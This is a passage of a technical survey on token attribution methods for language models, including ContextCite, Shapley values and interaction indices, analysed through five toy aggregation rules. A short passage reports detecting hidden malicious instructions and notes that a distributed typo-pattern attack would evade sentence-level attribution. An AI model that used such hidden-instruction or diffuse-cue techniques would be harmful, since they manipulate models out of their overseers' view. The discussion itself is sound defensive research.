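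The algorithm still estimates leave-one-out values, so it also misses redundant influence. When influence is spread most evenly, it needs about as much computation as testing every token. Under sum, each token's effect is 1/n, so distinguishing it from zero requires an ε below 1/n, which makes the second term in the formula larger than n. The experiment was a proof of concept on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The researchers scored that passage exactly and used sketches for the other 11.

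### Fitting a surrogate to random deletions

A surrogate is a simple formula that predicts how the output changes when different sets of tokens are missing. One such method is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, designed to trace a model's statements back to the text it was given. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, which are usually sentences but can be single words.
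2. Keep each source with probability one half, delete the others, and compute the probability p that the model would write its original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds.
4. Repeat with new random masks, 32 times or more.
5. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w_1x_1 + ... + w_dx_d, where x_i is 1 if source i was present and 0 otherwise. The weights w_i are the attribution scores.

The fit uses Lasso, a form of regression that minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|w_i|. The penalty sets many small weights to exactly zero, so the method assumes that few sources matter. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough to trace the response mainly to two of the sentences. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 observations. With Lasso, the number of masks needed grows roughly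 as k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number. Lasso therefore needs far fewer masks than ordinary regression when k is 2, but no fewer when k is close to d.

Random masks have an advantage over leave-one-out because they often remove several copies of a fact together. Suppose any one of k copies is enough for a correct answer. Each copy then matters only when the other k − 1 are missing, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). Each copy therefore gets a weight of 0.5 if there are two, 0.06 if there are five and 0.002 if there are ten. A surrogate can detect a fact that appears two or three times, but its scores fall quickly as the number of copies rises.

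Yuan and colleagues saw this division of credit when they ran ContextCite with 128 masks on their documents. When a copy was present, the marked passage scored about a third as high as a comparable passage without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies. The method registered the influence, but a reader looking only at the top few passages could easily miss it. The rankings were only moderately stable when the number of masks rose from 64 to 128.

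### The five rules under random masks

For a toy rule, the true coefficient of token i is the average of v over the masks that keep i minus its average over the masks that drop it. Under majority, token i decides the result only when exactly 50 of the other 100 tokens are present. The coefficient is therefore

C(100, 50) / 2^100 ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 tokens from 100. Every token has a positive coefficient, although both single-token tests give it zero. The table compares the two methods, assuming an unlimited number of masks.

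| Rule | Leave-one-out score | Coefficient under random masks | Variance that a linear fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/101 | 1/101 | 100% |
| Any | 0 | about 10^−30 | almost none |
| Majority | 0 | 0.08 | 64% |
| All | 1 | about 10^−30 | almost none |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | none |

The figure of 64 percent for majority assumes that the formula includes all 101 tokens. Each token's squared coefficient is its share of the variance, about 0.63 percent, so any ten tokens explain only about 6 percent. If Lasso keeps ten tokens, it loses most of the influence even if it estimates their coefficients perfectly.

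The estimates will not be perfect. With 64 masks, about 32 keep a given token and 32 drop it. Under majority, v is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the error in the difference between the two averages is

0.5 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.125

This is larger than the coefficient of 0.08. Before the Lasso penalty shrinks it, the largest of 101 such estimates would typically be close to 0.4, about five times the true value. The fit would tend to keep a few tokens whose estimates happened to be high, and with a new set of masks it would keep different ones. The result would look like any other sparse attribution, with a few words highlighted.

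More masks solve this problem for majority. Fitting all 101 coefficients without a sparsity penalty would take about 1,000 masks to reduce the error to 0.02, a quarter of the coefficient. The original 64 masks are too few to estimate 101 separate scores, but they are enough to show that the number of tokens matters. Fitting v against the number of tokens present would show that each extra token adds 0.08, with an error below 0.01.

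More masks don't help with *any* or *all*. The output of *any* changes only if a mask removes every token, and the output of *all* changes only if a mask keeps every token. Each has a probability of 1/2^101, so even a million masks would almost certainly give the same output every time, and the fit would set every weight to zero. Masks that keep nearly every token would reveal *all*, and masks that keep almost none would reveal *any*. Shapley values give these extreme sets more weight, which is one reason to consider them. With parity, the output changes constantly, but each token raises it as often as it lowers it, so the token's average effect is exactly zero.

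### Do a few sources usually suffice?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the sparsity assumption in ContextCite with evidence from news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. For each sentence that Llama-3-8B wrote, they counted a context sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even when the context was long. This leave-one-out test could miss a fact stated in three places, or fifty sentences that each change the probability by 5 percent.

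Their prediction tests are better evidence. With few masks, Lasso predicted the effects of new masks more accurately than ordinary regression did, which would be unlikely if most of the influence were spread evenly over many sentences. The scores also ranked the effects of new random deletions well. Under majority, a ten-token formula would correlate at only about 0.25 with the real output, so such a test would expose the failure. The researchers recommend this check to users and suggest that a linear surrogate may fail when many sources contain the same information.

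The tasks do favour sparse results, however. Each HotpotQA question comes with a few passages that contain the answer and others that are distractors. Attributing a summary one sentence at a time also favours sparse results, since a sentence usually reports one or two facts. None of these tasks involves explaining why a reply is formal, cautious or hostile, which probably depends on more of the prompt. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources on a reading test, the scores predicted the effects of deletion less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

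ContextCite also identified malicious instructions hidden in a document, ranking them first more than 95 percent of the time. Such an instruction is in one place and influences the model through its literal meaning. An attack that used a pattern of typos, as in the model hypnosis experiments, would spread its influence across the text, so there would be no single sentence to identify.

Those experiments show that a surrogate can detect distributed influence under other conditions. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted each additive formula to 12,000 prompts, so each of the ten versions of a sentence appeared in about 1,200 of them. They also replaced text instead of deleting it. Their basic approach is the same as ContextCite's, so the difference in what it can find comes largely from the number of prompts and the role of sparsity.

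One way to reduce the cost is to learn from many prompts at once. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2, which predicts the weights of a linear surrogate from the model's attention weights. These are the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a model has a separate set for each of its many attention heads. AT2 learns one coefficient per head:

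score of source i = Σ_h θ_h × (attention that head h gives to source i)

Learning AT2's coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less time than a single run. On two small models, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used many ablations for each example, even when the sources were single tokens.

AT2 has no sparsity penalty on tokens, so it can spread credit over a whole prompt. It also learns only one coefficient per head, so it can combine weak evidence from thousands of prompts. But it is still trained to predict the effects of deletion with a sum, which would not help in the any, all or parity cases. Its training examples are also mostly questions and instructions whose answers depend on content, and heads that are informative about content may be less informative about style.

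### Transformers are not naturally additive

A linear surrogate assumes that each token adds a fixed amount to the output. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that transformers without positional information can't behave this way, except in trivial cases. This is because attention computes a weighted average. If a prompt repeats one word, the model averages identical vectors, so the result is the same for two repetitions as for twenty. In an additive model, each repetition would change the output by the same amount.

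Real transformers do have position information, so the researchers also tested BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. They trained the models on texts generated from ten words with fixed weights, and labelled each text according to the sum of its weights. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant instead of rising. Simpler networks without attention learned the additive rule well. Texts made of one repeated word would have been very rare in training, which may explain part of the failure, but additive formulas also fitted the models' outputs poorly on the synthetic data.

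The researchers propose a surrogate called SLALOM that gives each token two scores, a value u_i and an importance s_i:

log-odds = Σ_i a_i u_i, where a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance determines the token's share of the average when other tokens are present. For example, "the" in a film review had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method. On average, it ranked tokens no better than Shapley values did, so its advantage was in predicting the size of changes.

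Averaging also creates redundancy. If 101 tokens have the same value and importance, the log-odds are the same whether one token remains or all of them do. This is the any rule, and leave-one-out would give every token a score of zero. Leave-one-out could therefore miss the influence of many similar cues in a prompt because attention averages them.

The result need not conflict with the model hypnosis experiments, where an additive formula fitted fairly well, because those experiments replaced tokens instead of deleting them. If a prompt always has L slots of equal importance, the SLALOM formula becomes (u_1 + ... + u_L)/L, which is additive. Deleting a token changes the number of terms in the average, while replacing it doesn't. An additive surrogate should therefore be more accurate for replacements than for deletions, to the extent that SLALOM describes the model.

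### What else changes when a token disappears

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie, then one that begins with "He". Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. The measured effect then includes both losing a fact and introducing a false claim.

The problem is worse for non-literal cues, because deletion changes several of them at once. Suppose typos influence a model's answer. Deleting the misspelled word "teh" removes a typo, but it also removes an article, shortens the prompt and makes the sentence less fluent. Correcting it to "the" would isolate the effect of the typo. Random masks cause greater damage. Removing half the words from a formal letter breaks its grammar, so a change in the model's tone could come from the broken grammar rather than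 from a loss of formality.

Token scores can be accurate without identifying the cause of a model's behavior. For example, if a model gives longer answers to longer prompts, deleting any token has a similar small effect, so all tokens get similar scores. These scores don't show that length is the cause. Replacing each token with a neutral one of the same length would make the effect disappear. Comparing the two tests would point to length, which neither test would do alone.

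Unnatural inputs also make it less clear what the scores measure. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends partly on accidents of training. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a prediction is explained by replacing the word with a special mask token and comparing the outputs. That token was absent from the task's training data, so the model's output for it depends heavily on factors such as the network's random starting values. Every attribution score uses that output as its baseline.

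Their solution was to train on incomplete inputs too. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label but at least half of the tokens replaced. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more robust to missing tokens. But retraining produces a different model, and people who want to explain a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it.

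More recent methods for large language models try to make the ablated input less unnatural instead. ContextCite normally deletes whole sentences, so the remaining text is grammatical. AT2 keeps the text in place and blocks the model's attention to the chosen tokens. As a control, Yuan and colleagues covered random lines of the same area and found that this changed between 3.7 and 10.1 percent of answers, which gives an idea of how much damage the masking itself does. Large language models were also trained on far more fragmentary text than the classifiers of 2021, so the problem may be smaller for them, though a prompt with half its tokens missing is still unusual.

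Replacing text with a natural alternative avoids most of these difficulties and can test a non-literal cue directly, but someone has to choose the alternatives. An investigator who suspects typos can correct them, and one who suspects tone can paraphrase, but a cue that nobody thinks to vary will stay the same in every version of the prompt and receive no score.

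## Do Shapley values recover distributed influence?

Shapley values also measure what a token does when many of the others are absent, so they give credit to redundant tokens that leave-one-out scores miss. Each of the 101 tokens gets a positive score, but that score is the same under all five rules, so it doesn't show whether a rule adds the tokens up, counts them as votes or requires all of them to be present. Estimating the score can also take millions of model runs.

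### Averaging over every order

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. For a prompt, the participants are the tokens and the proceeds are the output score v. We remove all n tokens, restore them one at a time, and record how much v changes when token i returns. The Shapley value φ_i is the average of this change over all n! orders of restoration. Whatever the order, each token returns to its original place in the text.

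Many orders have the same set S of tokens ahead of i, which allows a shorter formula:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The second is the effect of adding i to them. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, list four properties, or axioms, that the Shapley value satisfies, and no other formula satisfies all four:

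- Completeness, also called efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole change in output.
- Symmetry: if two tokens have the same effect on every set of other tokens, they get the same score.
- Linearity: if one output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the output scores zero.

### One score for five rules

The first two axioms determine the scores for the five rules. In each rule, v depends only on how many tokens are present, so any two tokens are interchangeable and must get the same score. The scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 1, so each of the 101 tokens scores 1/101, or about 0.0099, under sum, any, majority, all and parity.

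The formula gives the same answer. Let f(k) be the output with k tokens present. Token i is equally likely to come at any of the 101 places in the order, so

φ_i = (1/101) Σ_{k=0}^{100} [f(k+1) − f(k)] = [f(101) − f(0)] / 101 = 1/101

In each order of adding the tokens, the first token gets all the credit under the "any" rule, the 51st under "majority" and the last under "all". Under "parity", 51 tokens raise the output by 1 and 50 lower it by 1. Averaging over orders removes these differences because the intermediate values cancel. Any other rule that depends only on the number of tokens present, and outputs 0 with none and 1 with all, would produce the same 101 scores, whatever it outputs for the counts in between.

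Mitchell and colleagues take another formula for the Shapley value from a 1972 paper by Guillermo Owen. This formula connects the Shapley value to the tests in the previous sections. Let e(q) be the average effect of adding token i when each other token is present with probability q. Then φ_i is the area under e(q), ∫₀¹ e(q) dq.

| Rule | e(q) | At q = 0 | At q = 1/2 | At q = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
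| Sum | 1/101 | 1/101 | 1/101 | 1/101 | 1/101 |
| Any | (1 − q)^100 | 1 | about 10^−30 | 0 | 1/101 |
| Majority | C(100, 50) q^50 (1 − q)^50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 1/101 |
| All | q^100 | 0 | about 10^−30 | 1 | 1/101 |
| Parity | (1 − 2q)^100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/101 |

At q = 0, e(q) is the effect of adding one token to an empty prompt. At q = 1/2 it is the coefficient under random masks, and at q = 1 it is the leave-one-out score. Each of these tests gives zero or nearly zero under at least two of the rules. The Shapley value is the area under e(q) across all q, so it detects the influence under every rule. The curve is different for each rule, so plotting e(q) instead of reporting only the area would distinguish the rules.

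Completeness guarantees a positive total only when the full prompt and the empty one have different outputs. With parity over 100 tokens instead of 101, the full prompt has an even number of tokens, so v(N) = v(∅) = 0 and every token scores zero, even though adding or removing any one token always flips the output. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it says only that a token with no effect scores zero.

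### When sharing the credit helps

Averaging is most useful when a few tokens carry the same information. Suppose a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, states a number in three places, and the next step uses whichever value appears most often. Corrupting one of the three changes almost nothing, because the other two still form a majority. An investigator might conclude that the model isn't using its written reasoning at all.

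Each number has a Shapley value of 1/3, because the second number restored always completes the majority, and each number comes second in a third of the possible orders. If the model ignored all three numbers, their Shapley values would be zero. Three numbers give only eight combinations to run, so calculating the values exactly takes little compute.

By the same reasoning, Shapley values distinguish the majority rule from the rule in which any two of three particular tokens are enough. The single-token tests could not distinguish them. Under majority, every token has a Shapley value of 1/101. Under the other rule, the three tokens have values of 1/3 each and the rest have zero. Shapley values can therefore show how widely influence is spread, even when they don't show how the tokens combine.

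Shapley values also depend less on the choice of scale. In the earlier log-odds example, each token's Shapley value on the probability scale is about 0.0099, roughly a thousand times the effect of removing the token from the full prompt. The Shapley value is larger because it averages over sets of tokens, including some for which the probability is near 0.5 and adding one token changes it more. The typo and paraphrase prompts in the model hypnosis experiments push probabilities to similar extremes, so Shapley values should have the same advantage there.

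### How many runs it takes

Calculating Shapley values exactly for 101 tokens would require all 2^101 subsets, so in practice software samples random orders in which to add the tokens. Each order takes 102 runs of the model, from the empty prompt to the full one, and gives one measurement per token. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of orders.

Under majority, one token in each order gets a credit of 1 and the other 100 get nothing. A token's estimated score is the fraction of orders in which it comes 51st. With p = 1/101, the standard error relative to the score is

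√(p(1 − p)/m) / p = √(100/m)

Reducing the error to 10 percent therefore takes 10,000 orders, or about a million runs. The same holds for "any" and "all", where one token also receives all the credit in each order. Parity needs more orders because each measurement is +1 or −1 and the average is only 0.0099. The standard error after m orders is about 1/√m, so reducing the error to 10 percent takes about a million orders, or 100 million runs. For the sum, every measurement equals 1/101, so a single order gives the exact answer.

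A guarantee costs more than a typical error. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which retrieved passages to keep in a prompt, includes an error bound that holds for all n scores at once with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ B √(2 ln(2n/δ)/m) + 2ε

B is the largest possible effect of one addition. For 101 tokens, B = 1 and 95 percent confidence, reducing the first term to a tenth of 1/101 takes about 17 million orders. The second term comes from replacing the true value function with a trained approximation that may be off by ε. This saves runs of the large model, but even if ε is only 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.02, about twice the score of 1/101. An approximation accurate enough for ranking a dozen passages could be useless for measuring a hundred small effects.

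These figures apply to plain random sampling and sharp thresholds. If the tokens gradually push a probability from near 0 to near 1, as in the log-odds example, several tokens share the credit in each order, and about 240 orders are enough for a 10 percent error. On the log-odds scale, the token effects in that example simply add, so one order is enough. Choosing a scale on which effects nearly add can therefore save far more computation than improving the sampling algorithm.

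Better sampling helps in some cases. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the error for the same number of runs on tabular and image models by choosing orders that differ more from each other. A standard method pairs each order with its reverse so that their errors might cancel. This doesn't help under majority, because the 51st of 101 tokens is still the 51st when the order is reversed. It doesn't help under parity either, because every token keeps its +1 or −1.

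Stratified sampling, which puts each token at every place in the order, works much better for these rules. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a version of it to score the mathematical expressions in worked examples that precede a question. For the five rules, one could take a single order and repeatedly move the first token to the end until each token has been at every place once. This gives exact scores from 101 orders, or about 10,000 runs. The scores are exact only because the rules count tokens without regard to which ones are present. In a real prompt, two sets of 50 tokens can have very different effects, so some sampling noise would remain.

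Even 10,000 runs is a lot to explain one number. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that a token's value is worth measuring only if the benefit exceeds the cost. An investigation of one serious failure meets that condition more easily than a feature that explains every answer a chatbot gives.

### Why the scores are easy to overlook

With too few orders, sampling noise hides the even spread. Under majority, 100 orders already take about 10,000 runs, but each token comes 51st only about once on average. About 37 of the 101 tokens never come 51st, so they score zero, and the highest score is typically 0.04, four times the true value. The result looks like a few important words among many irrelevant ones, and a second set of 100 orders would give a different few words the high scores.

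Heatmaps that show only the highest scores add to the problem. With exact values, the ten tokens shown would be an arbitrary choice from 101 tokens with equal scores and would account for 10 percent of the effect. With values estimated from 100 orders, the top ten would appear to account for about 30 percent, because picking the highest estimates also picks the largest overestimates.

Completeness helps partly because it gives the scores a known total. Researchers could report what share of that total a heatmap's highlighted tokens hold, and a low share would show readers that most of the influence is elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it, such as the reference input and the value function. For long prompts, it would also be useful to report the number of sampled orders and the highlighted tokens' share of the total.

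Adding up the scores over a span of text also reduces the number of orders needed. Under majority, 50 of the 101 tokens have a combined Shapley value of 0.495, estimated as the fraction of orders in which any of them comes 51st. The error of this estimate is about 10 percent after 100 orders, whereas a single token needs 10,000. Under parity, a span of this length still takes about 10,000 orders, a hundredth of the number for one token. A study that can sample only a limited number of orders may therefore be able to show that a passage matters but not to rank the words in it.

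### Tools for language models

Chatbots add another difficulty because their outputs are usually random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens to the Shapley axioms when a tool reruns the model each time it needs v(S). Completeness relies on the values of the intermediate sets cancelling when the attributions are summed, since each value appears with a plus sign for one token and a minus sign for another. Two runs on the same set can give different answers, so the terms no longer cancel exactly and completeness fails.

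Their solution is to run each set once, store the result and reuse it. This restores completeness and reduces the number of runs from about n × 2^n to 2^n. But the stored result is only one of the answers the model might have given, so, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge, users may think the model is more consistent than it is. Averaging several runs for each set reduces the noise but takes more computation. Scoring the probability of one fixed response, as ContextCite does, also avoids the randomness, but the model's provider has to make probabilities available.

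For longer inputs, llmSHAP offers a sliding window. It calculates Shapley values among w neighbouring features while keeping all features outside the window, then shifts the window by one feature and averages the results. This takes about (n − w + 1) × 2^w runs, which is manageable for small w. But the method can miss redundancy for the same reason leave-one-out does, because it keeps everything else in place. Under majority, every token scores zero unless the window holds at least 51 tokens, and a window of that size has 2^51 subsets. Under any, every token scores zero even with a window of 100 tokens. Under all, a window of three gives each token 1/3, so the scores add up to about 34 instead of 1.

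Naudot and colleagues tested these variants by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. A window of three generally agreed with the full calculation more consistently than leave-one-out did. This is encouraging for short lists, but it doesn't show how well the window would work on a hundred tokens. They also measured changes in output by comparing sentence embeddings, which mainly reflect an answer's content, so the measured value might barely change if the tone shifted from formal to casual.

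*TokenShapley* takes a different route to lower costs. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, replace the language model with a simpler predictor for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. The method has three steps:

1. For each token in the context, store an embedding of the text that comes before it.
2. For a token in the response, find the stored embeddings most similar to that of the text before it.
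3. Let the context tokens that followed those similar passages vote on the next token, and set v(S) to 1 if the tokens in S vote for the one the model actually wrote.

Scoring all N context tokens takes time that grows at most as N², compared with 2^N for the general formula. The scores are exact, but they describe the vote, not the language model. A context token can receive a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. The number 087 could never receive one for "owl", and the words of a formal greeting could receive one for a formal reply only if the reply repeated them. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also scored only the ten nearest neighbours of each response token, so at most ten context tokens could receive a positive score for it.

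TokenShapley works well for the task it was designed for, finding the source of names, dates and other key words. On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, it chose the right passage about 92 percent of the time with Llama 3, compared with 84 percent for a method that compares hidden states. These labels show which passage supports the answer, but the model might have relied on something else. Another test comes closer to measuring what the model relied on, by removing the highest-scoring sentences from news articles. This lowered the log-probability of Llama's summary by 1.01 when TokenShapley scored the sentences and by 1.38 when ContextCite scored them using 64 masks. ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it fits its scores to the effects of such removals.

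Some newer methods avoid averaging over orders. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., ICML 2026) fits a causal model to the steps of a chain of thought, using a number of runs proportional to the number of steps. Splitting the text into a few dozen steps instead of thousands of tokens also greatly reduces the number of runs.

### Should redundant tokens share one credit?

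Completeness forces redundant tokens to divide a fixed total, and Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that this undervalues them. Their example has eight on/off inputs:

f = max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8)

Input 8 has a lower Shapley value than input 4 (2.5 versus 3.25), even though input 8 can add 7 to the output and input 4 can add only 4. Three other inputs can do almost everything that input 8 does, so it shares most of its credit with them, while input 4 has only weak substitutes. Saturation has the same effect. If a sigmoid is already close to its maximum, a strong input that pushes it further can score lower than a weaker input elsewhere.

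Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as a token's effect on the empty prompt plus a weighted sum of its interactions with other tokens. An interaction is how much a second token changes the effect of the first, and it is negative when the two are redundant. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), drops negative interactions. It gives input 8 a score of 7 and input 4 a score of 4.

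Applying their formula to the five rules gives each token about 0.01 under sum and all, 0.50 under majority, 1 under any and 50.5 under parity. API therefore distinguishes some rules that the Shapley value treats alike, but it does not distinguish sum from all. Its scores also need not add up to the output. They total 51 under majority and more than 5,000 under parity, although the output never exceeds 1.

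Whether this is an improvement depends on what the score is for. Giving each of 101 interchangeable complaints a score of 1/101 and giving each a score of 1 both describe the "any" rule correctly. The first suits someone dividing responsibility for the outcome among the complaints, and the second suits someone asking whether a single complaint would have been enough.

The evidence from language is thinner. Chang and colleagues applied both methods to a version of BERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews. They highlighted the 20 percent of tokens that each method scored highest. In one negative review, the estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer phrase makes more sense to a reader, but that doesn't show that it describes the model better. Judging scores by how sensible they look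 would also penalize any method that correctly identified a typo or an unrelated number as influential.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms for another reason. They prove that, for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a form of the dummy axiom must stay close to a simple gradient score, as long as its scores vary smoothly with the model. The bound loosens as the model's output curves more strongly. If the model is a plain sum, all such methods agree. For a sharp threshold like majority, the bound is too loose to constrain the scores much. They propose keeping only linearity and building the scores up from very simple functions.

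### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

The identical scores under the five rules illustrate a more general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. They asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution score can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that feature, such as whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

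The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously, and the baseline (the method's reference inputs) includes values outside the small range in question. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Take any two different local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any test that decides between them from the score alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the test's worst-case rates of correctly recognizing each behaviour, over all models in the class. The theorem states that

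specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the model and tossing a coin achieves exactly this limit, so no test based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the current input but get the same score. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity fix that feature's score as the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the current value is 0 and the baseline is 1. Both models output 0 at 0 and −1 at 1, but just above 0 one model's output rises and the other's falls. Both get a score of 0 − (−1) = 1. The same method can produce any score for any local behaviour, because the function can bend freely away from the current value.

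This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested average performance. For curves of the form f(x) = ax^k − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

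The theorem doesn't transfer directly to tokens that are either present or absent, since there is no small change between the two. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which might cover replacing one word with another. In the on/off setting, the five rules already show something similar without the theorem. A Shapley value of 1/101 is compatible with a leave-one-out effect of 0, 1/101 or 1, so we can't tell from the score alone whether deleting the token would change anything. Parity over 100 tokens shows that we can't tell from a score of zero either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case where this matters in practice, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

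The theorem doesn't rule out testing the model directly, by making small changes to a feature and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output can't change arbitrarily fast, and that the chance of missing an effect falls exponentially with the number of queries. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time and never report one that isn't there. This also takes a lot of computation, but the error rate has a proven bound.

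A narrower question can be much cheaper. Suppose an investigator knows that a prompt follows one of the five rules and wants to know which. Three runs are enough, keeping 1, 2 and 60 tokens:

| Rule | 1 token kept | 2 tokens kept | 60 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a real prompt, we wouldn't have a list of five candidates, and the result would depend on which tokens we kept as well as how many. Repeating the test with several random sets of each size would still take far less computation than estimating 101 Shapley values, and it would provide information that those values don't.

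In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a more recent impossibility theorem about models retrained from different random starting points on data with strongly correlated features. One model may rely mostly on a person's income and the next on their ratio of debt to income. No single ranking of features can match every such model, stay the same across all of them and decide every pair of features. Caraker and colleagues call the last property "complete", which is different from the completeness that means scores add up. They also describe the earlier theorem as showing that that kind of completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both, and the theorem is about what one can infer from such scores. Their own result limits claims about which features matter in general for a type of model, but it doesn't rule out calculating exact Shapley values for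 one fixed language model and one prompt.

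## Do interaction methods close the gap?

Interaction methods score groups of tokens as well as single tokens, so they can detect effects that no token has alone. They work well when a few small groups account for most of the output. When 101 tokens share the influence evenly, most standard indices give every pair a score of zero, and one index divides the effect into thousands of tiny scores. Newer methods can search prompts of about 1,000 words for interactions, but they assume only a few groups matter.

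### What two tokens do together

Most interaction scores start from the second-order difference. For tokens i and j, and a set S of other tokens that are present, it is

Δ_ij v(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between tokens i and j is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect when j is absent. It is positive for synergy, negative for redundancy and zero if neither token changes the other's effect. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give the example of a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie". In a version of BERT trained on reviews, "not" and "bad" each had a weak score, but the pair had a strong positive one.

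The difference depends on which other tokens are in S, so an index has to average over many sets. Three indices do this with different weights:

- The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one unit, adds everything in random order, and takes S to be the tokens that come before the unit. Each possible size of S gets the same total weight.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, keeps i and j separate and takes S to be the tokens that come before both. Small sets therefore get more weight. When the index stops at pairs, each single token's score is its effect on the empty prompt, and all the scores together add up to v(N) − v(∅).
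- The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set S the same weight. Most sets contain about half of the tokens, so the index mainly measures interactions in half-empty prompts.

### The majority rule under each index

Under majority, two tokens i and j interact only when the other 99 are almost evenly split between present and absent. With 49 others present, adding i or j alone brings the total to 50, which isn't enough, but adding both brings it to 51, so the second-order difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With 50 others present, either token alone is enough, so the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With any other number present, it is zero.

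The Shapley interaction index gives each of the 100 possible subset sizes a weight of 1/100, so every pair scores 1/100 − 1/100 = 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives size 49 a weight of 51/5,050 and size 50 a weight of 50/5,050, so every pair scores 1/5,050. The Banzhaf index also gives zero, because 99 tokens have as many subsets of size 49 as of size 50.

| Rule | Shapley interaction, per pair | Shapley-Taylor, per pair | Banzhaf interaction, per pair |
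|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any | −0.01 | −0.02 | about −10^−30 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.0002 | about 10^−30 |
| Parity | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |

Pair scores do separate some rules that Shapley values treat alike. But the Shapley interaction index cannot tell majority from sum, where the tokens don't interact at all, and the Shapley-Taylor index cannot tell majority from all. For rules that depend only on the number of tokens present, the intermediate values cancel again. Let f(k) be the output with k tokens. The Shapley interaction index of a pair is then

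[(f(101) − f(100)) − (f(1) − f(0))] / 100

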